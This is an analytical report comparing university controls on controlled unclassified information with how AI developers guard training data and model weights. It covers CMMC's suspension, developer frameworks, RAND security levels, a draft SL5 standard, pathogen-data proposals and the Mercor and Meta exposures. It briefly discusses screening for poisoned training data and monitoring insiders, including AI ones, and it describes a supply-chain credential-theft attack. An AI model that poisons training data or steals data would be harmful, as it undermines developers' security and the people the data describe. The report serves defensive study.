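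Neither university admitted liability, and the Justice Department described the claims in both settlements as allegations only. Georgia Tech had publicly disputed the case, saying that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, that the results had been published openly, and that no data had leaked. No court decided who was right. The case shows that the parties to a contract can disagree about whether it involves CUI even years after the work is done.

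An outside assessment might well have caught the problem with the score of 98, because an assessor has to start from a system security plan for a particular system. The conduct alleged at Penn State would be harder to catch, because an assessor can confirm that a control is missing but can only guess whether the university will add it by the promised date. CMMC's 180-day limit on open gaps reduces that risk but does not remove it.

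### What a false affirmation can cost

The False Claims Act imposes liability only for knowing falsehoods, but "knowing" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A university official who signs an affirmation without asking whether it is accurate can therefore be liable, while one who checks carefully and makes an honest mistake should not be.

An organisation that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose the Air Force has paid 24 monthly invoices totalling $600,000 for the alloy research, and the university's affirmation was recklessly false throughout. If a court decided the research was worth nothing to the Air Force without the promised security, the university would owe $1.8 million and 24 penalties. The university would argue that the Air Force had received a good model of the alloy and had lost very little. Arguments like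 this are one reason both sides often prefer to settle.

The Act also gives whistleblowers a share of the proceeds from their lawsuits, normally between 15 and 25 per cent if the government takes over the case. Decker received 20 per cent, and the Georgia Tech whistleblowers received 23 per cent. These lawsuits are filed in secret and stay secret while the Justice Department investigates. The compliance vendor Ancitus warns chief executives that they could personally face criminal prosecution under a separate law if they sign a false affirmation.

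Whistleblowers can give an outsider inside knowledge that an assessment does not. An assessor spends a limited time in an enclave and sees what the university has prepared, while Craig, Koza and Decker had worked inside the institutions and knew how they ran. At an AI developer, only insiders may know how many copies of a dataset exist, so paying whistleblowers could be more useful than any individual technical control.

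But the Act works only if an insider notices a problem, understands that it breaks a contract and is willing to risk their career by reporting it. If a university's staff sincerely believe that a mistaken inventory is correct, no one will sue. The process is also slow. Georgia Tech submitted its disputed score in December 2020 and settled almost five years later, which would have given anyone who wanted the lab's data plenty of time to take it.

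The larger obstacle for AI is that the False Claims Act requires a claim for federal money. If a developer falsely tells the public that only 20 employees can open its store of user conversations, the Act does not apply, because the government has paid nothing for the promise. A developer with a defence contract could be liable for false statements about the data it handles under that contract, but normally not for false statements about its much larger collection of web pages and licensed books. Other laws punish companies for deceiving customers or investors, but a regulator that wanted signed affirmations, triple damages and whistleblower rewards together would need new legislation or a contract that created something similar.

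### The suspension of outside assessments

The Department of War was supposed to make third-party certification a general condition for contracts involving CUI from 10 November 2026, but suspended it on 13 July. In the department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. They said government inspectors would continue to assess selected contractors.

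Under the DoD CIO memo, new contracts may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 while the suspension lasts. According to *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, contracting officers must also remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts when they next modify them or before they extend them. The briefing suggests that the risk of False Claims Act liability may even have grown, because the government now relies mainly on contractors' own statements.

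The department gave a new task force 60 days to recommend reforms. Its members come from the department's own directorates, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, would not name them but promised to publish their report.

By 9 September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Davies said that over half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). People who answer a request about reducing burdens are likely to feel burdened, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general want. Davies also complained that an assessment only checks compliance at one moment, and said that "Compliance doesn't equal security".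 The department wants something more continuous.

In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These steps do not themselves change what a contract can require. Until the department replaces the July memo, a university handling CUI in December 2026 has to assess itself, affirm the result and be ready for a possible inspection. The Cyber AB expects lasting reform to need another round of federal rulemaking. It has also asked the department to ensure that existing certificates keep their value, which suggests that those held by universities such as CU Boulder could lose it.

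Congress wants to extend CMMC to AI, but the department has halted the part of CMMC that involves an independent check.

### The arguments over cost and paperwork

The government's reasons for suspending certification are its cost and a shortage of assessors. The cost figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration | About $593,800 | Compliance for a small firm that needs third-party certification |
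| Small Business Administration | About $388,600 | Compliance for a small firm that can assess itself |
| Department of War | About $150,000 | Average Level 2 compliance, per contractor |
| Department of Defense, 2021 | $4,042 to $117,768 | An assessment, depending on its type |
| CyberSheath survey, 2026 | $155,204 a year | Average budget for complying with the defence rules |

*Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, reports the Small Business Administration's estimates. By these estimates, a small firm that can assess itself would still pay about two-thirds as much as one that needs an outside assessor. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the gap is not exactly the price of the assessor. Still, most of the expense seems to come from meeting the standard, which the suspension leaves in place. The Cyber AB makes the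 same point and suggests tax credits, grants or a secure environment that small contractors could share.

The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument. According to Jenner & Block, more than 100,000 contractors would eventually need an assessment. The Cyber AB counted just over 110 authorised assessment firms in August, and about 2,000 certifications since early 2025. Because certificates last three years, each firm would have to complete about 300 assessments a year. GAO warned in March that the department had no documented plan for dealing with a shortage, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The Cyber AB replies that capacity was growing and would have been sufficient by the end of 2028.

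More assessors would help only if they were competent. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* made 10 recommendations about how the department authorises assessment firms. The auditors warned that without an effective process, the department cannot be sure the firms are qualified. Checking the firms also takes time, because government inspectors have to assess each one before it can start work.

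Neither of the government's objections applies much to the largest AI developers. There are too few of them to exhaust the supply of assessors, and $593,800 is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Finding assessors who understand training clusters would probably be harder than paying for them.

Universities, by contrast, complain that CMMC is a poor fit for open campuses and for research projects that involve several institutions or countries (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). EDUCAUSE argued that documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures, and that institutions could use the money to reduce real risks. It also objected to controls that assume an organisation runs its own servers, when many now rent them from a cloud provider.

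The Cyber AB largely agrees about paperwork. It described policies written to match the wording that assessors look for, and exercises run "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". As an accreditation body, it has little reason to exaggerate that problem. But some paperwork is necessary for verification, because an outsider cannot check an enclave without an accurate account of its boundary and the related records. The documents to cut are those that an assessor could replace by testing the system directly. The Cyber AB suggests dropping written policies for controls that can be verified another way.

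EDUCAUSE also warned that if the department relies on self-assessment and the False Claims Act instead of certification, universities avoid the cost of assessors but face more risk of litigation, even when they are trying to comply. It therefore asked for a "safe harbor" for organisations that follow published guidance in good faith and document reasonable diligence. The request has some merit, because the standard leaves a good deal to judgement and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a university that wins. But a protected organisation could keep documents that make it look diligent and stop looking for problems. Requiring periodic outside tests would avoid much of that risk, though it would bring back some of the cost.

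The Cyber AB says there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. It says the department already tried self-assessment, backed by the threat of the False Claims Act, and that it failed. The 2019 and 2022 audits partly support this, since they found that many contractors had not met the standard they had promised to meet. But government inspectors did the checking, so the audits do not show that private assessors would have done better than self-assessment. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), by a former chief information officer of the department, also argues against loosening the standard.

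Some proposals fall between the two positions. Leslie Beavers, another former official in that office, told GovCIO Media that companies could assess themselves while the government scanned the parts of their networks that face the internet. Beavers thought this might provide 80 or 90 per cent of the assurance at a much larger scale. External scans could work reasonably well for finding unpatched servers, but they would not show who had opened a file inside an enclave, which is often what an outsider wants to know about sensitive training data. The Cyber AB's own suggestion, continuous monitoring with smaller assessments after major changes, would come closer to providing that information because it would use records from inside the system.

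### Whether compliance prevents breaches

None of these inspections, surveys or settlements shows that compliant enclaves suffer fewer breaches. The auditors recorded which controls were missing and warned of what attackers might do, but they did not compare what happened to contractors with and without the controls. The 248 incident reports that prompted the 2019 audit are not broken down by how well each contractor complied. Neither university settlement depended on anyone having stolen data.

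Some of the controls are likely to help. The Cyber AB singles out multi-factor authentication because so many attacks on defence contractors start with stolen passwords. But a score of 110 may not make an enclave much safer than a score of 95, especially when the missing points may concern documents.

A proper test would follow many enclaves for several years and compare breaches at those that passed an outside assessment with breaches at those that did not. It would have to account for the fact that some hold data that foreign governments badly want. It would also need a way to find breaches that the organisations missed. Organisations with good logs will detect and report intrusions that careless ones miss, so a count of reported incidents could make the better-run enclaves look worse.

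## What AI developers and governments have written about protecting training data

A university's duties for handling CUI come from a contract and a federal standard, while AI developers mostly write their own rules. They set these out in safety frameworks, which are public documents about how a company will manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each publish one. The frameworks mainly cover dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights, with much less on training data.

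### What the four developers promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the most explicit about data. It lists training data, model weights and customer data among the critical assets that OpenAI's security programme protects from unauthorised access or disclosure. For unreleased weights, it specifies encryption in storage and in transit, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, continuous monitoring and detailed logging.

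OpenAI's document gives no matching list for training data. OpenAI states that it intends to protect the data, but not who may open them, whether it logs each access or how long it keeps the logs. However, it calls its list non-exhaustive, and some of its general measures, such as screening staff and watching for unusual activity by insiders, presumably apply to people who work with data.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a second document, contains the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework and adding stronger monitoring throughout development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

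Anthropic gives more detail about access to weights. The updates page for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 list of controls planned for ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a hardware key, a justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic would also monitor access and plant fake weights to catch intruders. The list was non-binding, but many of the measures were already in place. Anthropic now applies ASL-3 protections to its most powerful models.

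The same list includes clearance levels and data classification for "sensitive assets and data", such as training techniques. That could easily include a training corpus, but Anthropic does not mention one. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It has since rewritten the whole policy, but the exclusion shows that a standard for protecting weights may do little to protect data, because an engineer who prepares a dataset can usually already read it.

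Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development activities by January 2027, and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. If the records cover who opens and alters training data, an inspector could use them much like the audit logs of a university's enclave. Anthropic also aims to harden its internal systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise its model weights or training.

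In one of its checks, Anthropic sampled its post-training data (the examples and rewards that shape a model's behaviour late in training) to see whether the data agreed with the constitution it has written for its Claude models. The check found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The check examined what the data would teach a model, and would not have shown whether someone had copied the data.

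Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside review of the company's risk reports. An oversight trust can request these reviews and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers could ask about access to training data, but that is not the main purpose of the reviews.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines security mitigations as measures to stop people stealing model weights or altering them without permission. Google tests its security infrastructure through penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find weaknesses. The framework recommends a level of security for the weights of a model that reaches a dangerous capability, but the company may decide that its existing security is adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes a higher security level for models open to misuse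 but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. Google says that the framework covers only severe risks and that the company's other security rules may be stricter. Those other rules would probably cover a leak of users' conversations.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has a similar scope, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced it as a more rigorous version of the company's original 2025 framework, which promised to restrict the most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Theft of a medical dataset would matter under the new framework only if it contributed to one of the three risks.

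### What the certificates cover

OpenAI reports SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described for a system worked over a period, usually several months. For ISO 27001, an outside certifier checks that the company has a working process for managing information security. The certificate states which parts of the company's work it covers. OpenAI also describes its programme as "aligned with" three related ISO standards on cloud services and privacy, which is a weaker claim than certification.

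By 2025 Anthropic also listed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among its credentials, and Google Cloud held both as well as FedRAMP authorisation. FedRAMP covers the service an agency uses, so an agency that reaches a model through an approved cloud has some assurance about what happens to its own prompts, but very little about how the developer stored the training data.

The value of any of these certificates to an outsider depends on which systems the company submitted for audit, just as a CMMC result depends on the boundary that a university draws. Business customers usually ask for a SOC 2 report to find out whether their own data are safe in the product, and an audit designed for them need not include the training cluster. OpenAI connects its audits to a programme that covers training data, but does not state in the framework which systems the auditors examined. Training systems may be in scope at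 any of the four companies, but an outsider cannot tell from the name of a certificate.

### RAND's scale of attackers

Google DeepMind's new level for misuse risks, which the commentary calls Security Level 2+, adapts a scale that the non-profit research organisation RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. Each level of the scale describes the strongest attacker a developer's defences should be able to stop.

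| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
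| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind's version starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. RAND's levels do not convert neatly into CMMC scores, because a CMMC score counts requirements and does not estimate who could still get in.

In July 2026 RAND extended the approach to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five matching security levels. Unlike weights, an insight may exist in code, documents and people's heads rather than in a single file, and an employee can give it away in a short conversation. The report's main recommendation is therefore compartmentalisation,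 so that few people know a complete insight. From the third level up, it adds formal classification and controls on insiders. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel.

Training data fall between the two. Developers can encrypt the files and log who opens them, as they can with weights. But they also copy the data many times, and a reader can remember a patient's diagnosis without copying anything. A scale for training data would probably have to include both technical barriers around each place the data are stored and the limits RAND emphasizes on what any one person sees.

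### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from leading AI developers, published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level, in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this does not mean that either endorses the draft.

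The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of controls from which NIST tailored the universities' standard, SP 800-171. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, one control requires an organisation to enforce its policy on where information may flow, but leaves the policy blank. The draft fills that blank with a rule that all data from outside must stay in a separate staging area until they pass screening. Assessors who know SP 800-171 would recognise much of the structure.

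Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Weight enclaves within that network would hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them, including training systems. Only approved and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, and engineers could not write and run code there interactively. Each enclave would have to fit within one physical facility.

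The hardware would also limit how fast data could leave. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the enclave can send out 100 kilobytes a second, stealing the weights over the network would take more than seven months, even if every other defence failed. Stealing a one-gigabyte file of dangerous biological data would take less than three hours. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. A developer would need another defence for a small, dangerous dataset.

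The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone would complete a detailed background disclosure based on the government's security clearance form. At the third level, staff would have to report foreign contacts. At the top two, the company would also interview the employee and their referees. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present.

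A person's level depends on their access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Someone who handles only raw medical records could therefore be assigned a fairly low level, even though the records are extremely sensitive. A version for training data would also have to count access to the data.

Five of the draft's 43 controls deal directly with incoming data, and they mostly protect the model from poisoned data. After outside data reach the staging area, software scans them for signs of an attack and quarantines anything suspicious. People then review all or a sample of the quarantined material. The developer must also record which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan the data when detection improves.

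Unlike NIST SP 800-171, the SL5 draft treats poisoned training data as a kind of malicious code. Scans may not catch it, however, as Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. For an outsider, the screening records may be more useful than the scans, because they would show what entered the system, when it arrived and how the developer checked it.

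The draft does less to protect the people described in the data. Its isolated network would make remote theft of a corpus much harder, and a data supplier could check that the chips are running the right code before sending anything sensitive, because the chips can prove what they are running. But the draft is partial and leaves developers to take most of the ordinary controls from existing high-security baselines. It contains no rules on where data came from or what the developer may use them for.

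The draft also leaves the problem of self-assessment unsolved, because a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Contractors' scores of their own systems have often turned out to be wrong, so that question should be answered before anyone relies on an SL5 label.

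### Legal duties to guard data, and to describe them

The most direct legal duty to protect training data is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. It requires the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and then impose it on contractors. The framework must cover data poisoning and the theft or accidental exposure of data. The department must, as far as feasible, build it as "an extension or augmentation" of existing programmes, including CMMC.

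The framework covers "an artificial intelligence or machine learning system acquired by the Department of Defense" and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights and "data used in the development of such system".

Read literally, this duty goes well beyond the CUI rules. If the department acquired a commercial chatbot, the web pages and licensed books used to train it would be part of the covered technology, even though no agency had supplied them. The duty may be narrower in practice, because it applies only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems under an agreement with the department. Congress also told the department to tailor the requirements to each technology and to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

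The act became law on 18 December 2025, but developers do not yet have rules to follow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. It adds that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to finalise. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, were still writing about the framework in the future tense in July. They doubted that the department would give security much weight, because a January memo on its AI strategy had declared that "speed wins". The department suspended CMMC's outside assessments the same month, which makes the programme an unreliable basis for new AI rules.

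Two neighbouring provisions are less useful to outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI systems that the department uses, and Section 6601 tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. This guidance may help developers, but it does not give anyone the right to inspect them.

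California and the European Union also regulate large AI developers, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The security requirements in these rules focus on models, and the requirements for training data are mainly that developers describe it.

| Rule | Duty to describe training data | Duty to guard training data |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | None | Yes, for systems the department acquires, once it writes the rules |
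| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Publish a summary of the content used for training | Indirect; the security measures centre on the model and its infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | None | Indirect; developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| California AB 2013 | Publish a summary of the datasets | None |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. OpenAI's list of security measures closely follows the Code's headings, which may be why it describes protections for weights in detail but has no separate entry for training data.

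Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. A developer could comply in full and still leave the datasets on an unprotected server. The summary can still help with verification, because an inspector who reads that a company trained on licensed medical records knows to ask where those records are and who can open them. However, it would not reveal a copy that the company had forgotten.

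SB 53 may be more useful than its wording on security suggests, because it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 names training data as a protected asset. If the company left that data unprotected while telling the public that it followed the framework, California might have a case. This prohibition is the closest that existing law comes to the affirmations that universities sign, but it is weaker because a promise to protect data without naming any controls is hard to prove false, the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and whistleblowers get no share of the penalty.

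### A proposal to restrict pathogen data

None of these rules specifies which training data are too dangerous to leave open. For CUI, the government decides this through its registry of categories. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for a narrow class of biological data.

| Level | Examples | Proposed access |
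|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | Genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with audit logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Tests of which animals a virus can infect | Accredited users with hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Tests of how human viruses spread or evade immunity | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
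| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread more easily or cause worse disease than known natural strains | As BDL-3, with advance screening |

The case for restricting such data depends on whether a model needs it to become dangerous. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers trained their model on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans.

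Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, the kind of data that had been left out, and tested it on sequences withheld from that training. It predicted these better than before, and also improved at predicting which variants of the virus that causes Covid-19 would escape immunity. This is good evidence that the data matter. It also shows that leaving data out offers limited protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone who has the data can add them back through further training.

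Filtering can also fail without any retraining. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which ESM3, despite the filtering, reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that developers need several layers of protection, including checks on where data came from, limits on access and monitoring after release.

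Developers currently have no agreed list of which viral data to exclude, and some make their "best guess", Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues think self-regulation is probably inappropriate for this risk and want Congress to create an independent board to write the categories. Unlike most US rules on research, the board's rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The proposal would also give researchers a guaranteed timetable for decisions and a right of appeal.

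The secure environments for the top two levels would work much like a university enclave. Researchers would bring their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. For the most hazardous data, the export ban would also cover the weights of any model trained on them, whereas the CUI regulation leaves open whether its controls extend to weights. Existing environments of this kind hold health records and have not had to support large training runs, so the authors suggest special computing clusters or partnerships with the big cloud companies.

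The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict viral genomes already online. Its categories are also provisional. The authors assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially dangerous, but they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. During an outbreak, scientists most need to share data quickly, but the data may also be most open to misuse. The authors would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but someone would have to decide very quickly.

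### Whether developers' practices are weaker

Judging by published documents, the claim that AI developers have weaker controls than universities looks doubtful for model weights. OpenAI lists approval by a second person as a condition of access to its weights, and Anthropic planned to require the same approval and to use decoy files to catch intruders. NIST SP 800-171 requires neither measure. The companies have published too little about training data to show whether the claim is true there.

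Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company lacks a control or has not published it. The clearest evidence that a control is absent is the company's own admission. Anthropic's goal of comprehensive central records implies that its records were still incomplete in October 2026. It has also only prototyped doing its most sensitive work under extreme security, and the prototype largely left out physical security. Neither gap puts Anthropic behind a typical university, since universities may choose which events to log and many run their enclaves in a commercial cloud.

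OpenAI may have strict rules about who can open its training data that it has not published. Anthropic openly redacts its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its board, its oversight trust and all full-time employees. This precaution is reasonable, and universities do not normally publish their system security plans either. But a university has to show its plan to an assessor or government inspector who asks for it, which makes secrecy towards the public much less of a problem.

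Other controls are public, but outsiders cannot see the results of any check. OpenAI describes multi-party approval for access to weights and reports that outside auditors test its security, but it does not publish their findings. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's safety rules, asks for transparent external audits, or at least the results of penetration tests. Outsiders have much the same difficulty with universities that assess themselves, as the Georgia Tech case showed, although a false score can cost a university money under the False Claims Act. Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators deeper access, but mainly to study how models behave.

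A regulator could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by asking the four developers for their SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Every SOC 2 report describes the system that the auditors examined, and every ISO 27001 certificate states its scope, so these documents would show whether anyone independent has looked at the developers' training-data stores.

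## Breaches and outside inspections at AI developers

AI developers have published little about who can open their training data, so much of the evidence comes from breaches by thieves and from inspections by invited evaluators and by opposing lawyers in copyright lawsuits.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor is one of the vendors that hire experts to write and grade training material for AI developers. When attackers broke into its systems in March 2026, its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It held the experts' personal records, such as recorded job interviews and identity documents, and project material for the developers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), this material may have included criteria for selecting data, labelling procedures and training strategies, which a rival would find harder to reproduce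 than a dataset. Some of it was probably stored in ordinary office software. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable and Notion among its project tools.

The attack on Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Through Trivy, the group stole the login of someone who maintained LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. It then released two versions of LiteLLM containing code that collected passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them. The two versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) adds that the intruders reportedly entered Mercor with a stolen credential for its VPN, the service that lets staff connect remotely.

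Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed the theft and published samples. The samples appeared to be Slack data, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor confirmed a breach at once but did not immediately answer questions about the gang's claims (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). It published its findings in late June in a statement (Mercor, 2026) and in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the people affected.

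| | What Mercor confirmed | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An intruder could reach some systems between 24 and 30 March | Entry through a stolen VPN credential |
| Amount taken | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gave no figure | About four terabytes: 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and some 3 TB of interviews and identity documents |
| Experts | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | More than 40,000 people exposed |
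| Customers | "Very limited" impact on their information | Theft of customers' datasets and details of secret projects |

The two figures for the number of people may both be right, because 40,000 is less than 1 per cent of five million. The amount of data is less certain. Smalley reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes rather than four terabytes, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. Sources also disagree about the date of the poisoned release. The Next Web puts it on 27 March, but Mercor says the intruder first had access on 24 March, and Hartman reports that LiteLLM had stopped issuing new versions by 25 March.

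The public still does not know whether the attackers took training datasets, which is the main question for AI developers. Mercor said that the damage was limited because many customers work on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings that concerned it. This may have satisfied OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not help anyone else who wants to know what happened to the data.

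Mercor's customers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with the company, as a spokesman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026, *USA*), and later ended it after a security review (Teiss, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment. In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. By July Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Fear of losing customers therefore looks like a weak reason for a data vendor to spend heavily on security, although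 losing Meta must have hurt Mercor.

Contractors also sued, and Bindley counted at least seven proposed class actions within weeks. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes one alleging that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, limit staff access to it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. Another, listed by ComplianceHub.Wiki, also names Delve Technologies, which sells compliance software, and the company behind LiteLLM. Mercor strongly disputes the claims against it, which remain allegations.

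### What an enclave might have prevented

NIST SP 800-171 has requirements that address each stage of the attack, though some do so only partly. Under requirement 3.4.8, an organisation must either block known bad programs or allow only approved ones to run. A machine with no internet access, like most of those in the University of Florida's enclave, could not have fetched the poisoned update by itself. The bad versions were online so briefly that even a rule that staff wait a day before installing updates would probably have been enough.

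However, a university could approve LiteLLM, let it update automatically and still meet the requirement. The poisoned versions came from its usual source under its usual name. The supply-chain requirements in Revision 3 might have helped, but defence contractors do not yet have to meet them.

Requirement 3.5.3, on multifactor authentication, addresses stolen passwords, but it is unclear whether Mercor's VPN required a second factor. Requirements 3.13.6 and 3.14.6, on blocking and monitoring network traffic, might have exposed the theft while it was under way. If the gang took four terabytes in seven days, it averaged more than six megabytes a second. That rate should set off an alarm in an enclave built for a few engineers, but it might look normal at a company that records thousands of video interviews.

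Mercor lists several repairs, including an audit of all outside software, regular replacement of credentials, tighter network controls and round-the-clock monitoring. Most of these have counterparts in the 110 requirements, but round-the-clock monitoring is closer to CMMC Level 3.

The enclave rules also cover subcontractors, which may matter more than any of these controls. The DFARS clause requires a defence contractor to impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle CUI, so the data is supposed to stay protected when it is passed on. AI developers may well put strict security terms in their contracts with vendors, but those contracts are private. An inspector who examined only OpenAI's or Anthropic's own servers in February 2026 could have found everything in order and learned nothing about the copies and instructions at Mercor.

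### Other exposures

In April 2026 Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to teach AI models how people use computers. It paused the programme two months later, after documents showed that anyone at the company could read the collected data. Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the contents. HR Brew's *Meta's employee tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data* reports that they also included one employee's tax and medical records. Apostol's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* mentions earlier reports that the programme collected more than Meta had described and stored it unencrypted.

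This clearly fails two enclave requirements, 3.1.5, on privileges, and 3.13.16, on protecting stored data. An assessor who asked for the list of authorised users would have quickly found that it included the entire workforce. Meta told Reuters it had "no indication at this time" that employees had accessed the data improperly. How reassuring that is depends on whether Meta kept logs from which it could count the employees who opened the files. Without logs, it might have no indication of improper access even if some had occurred.

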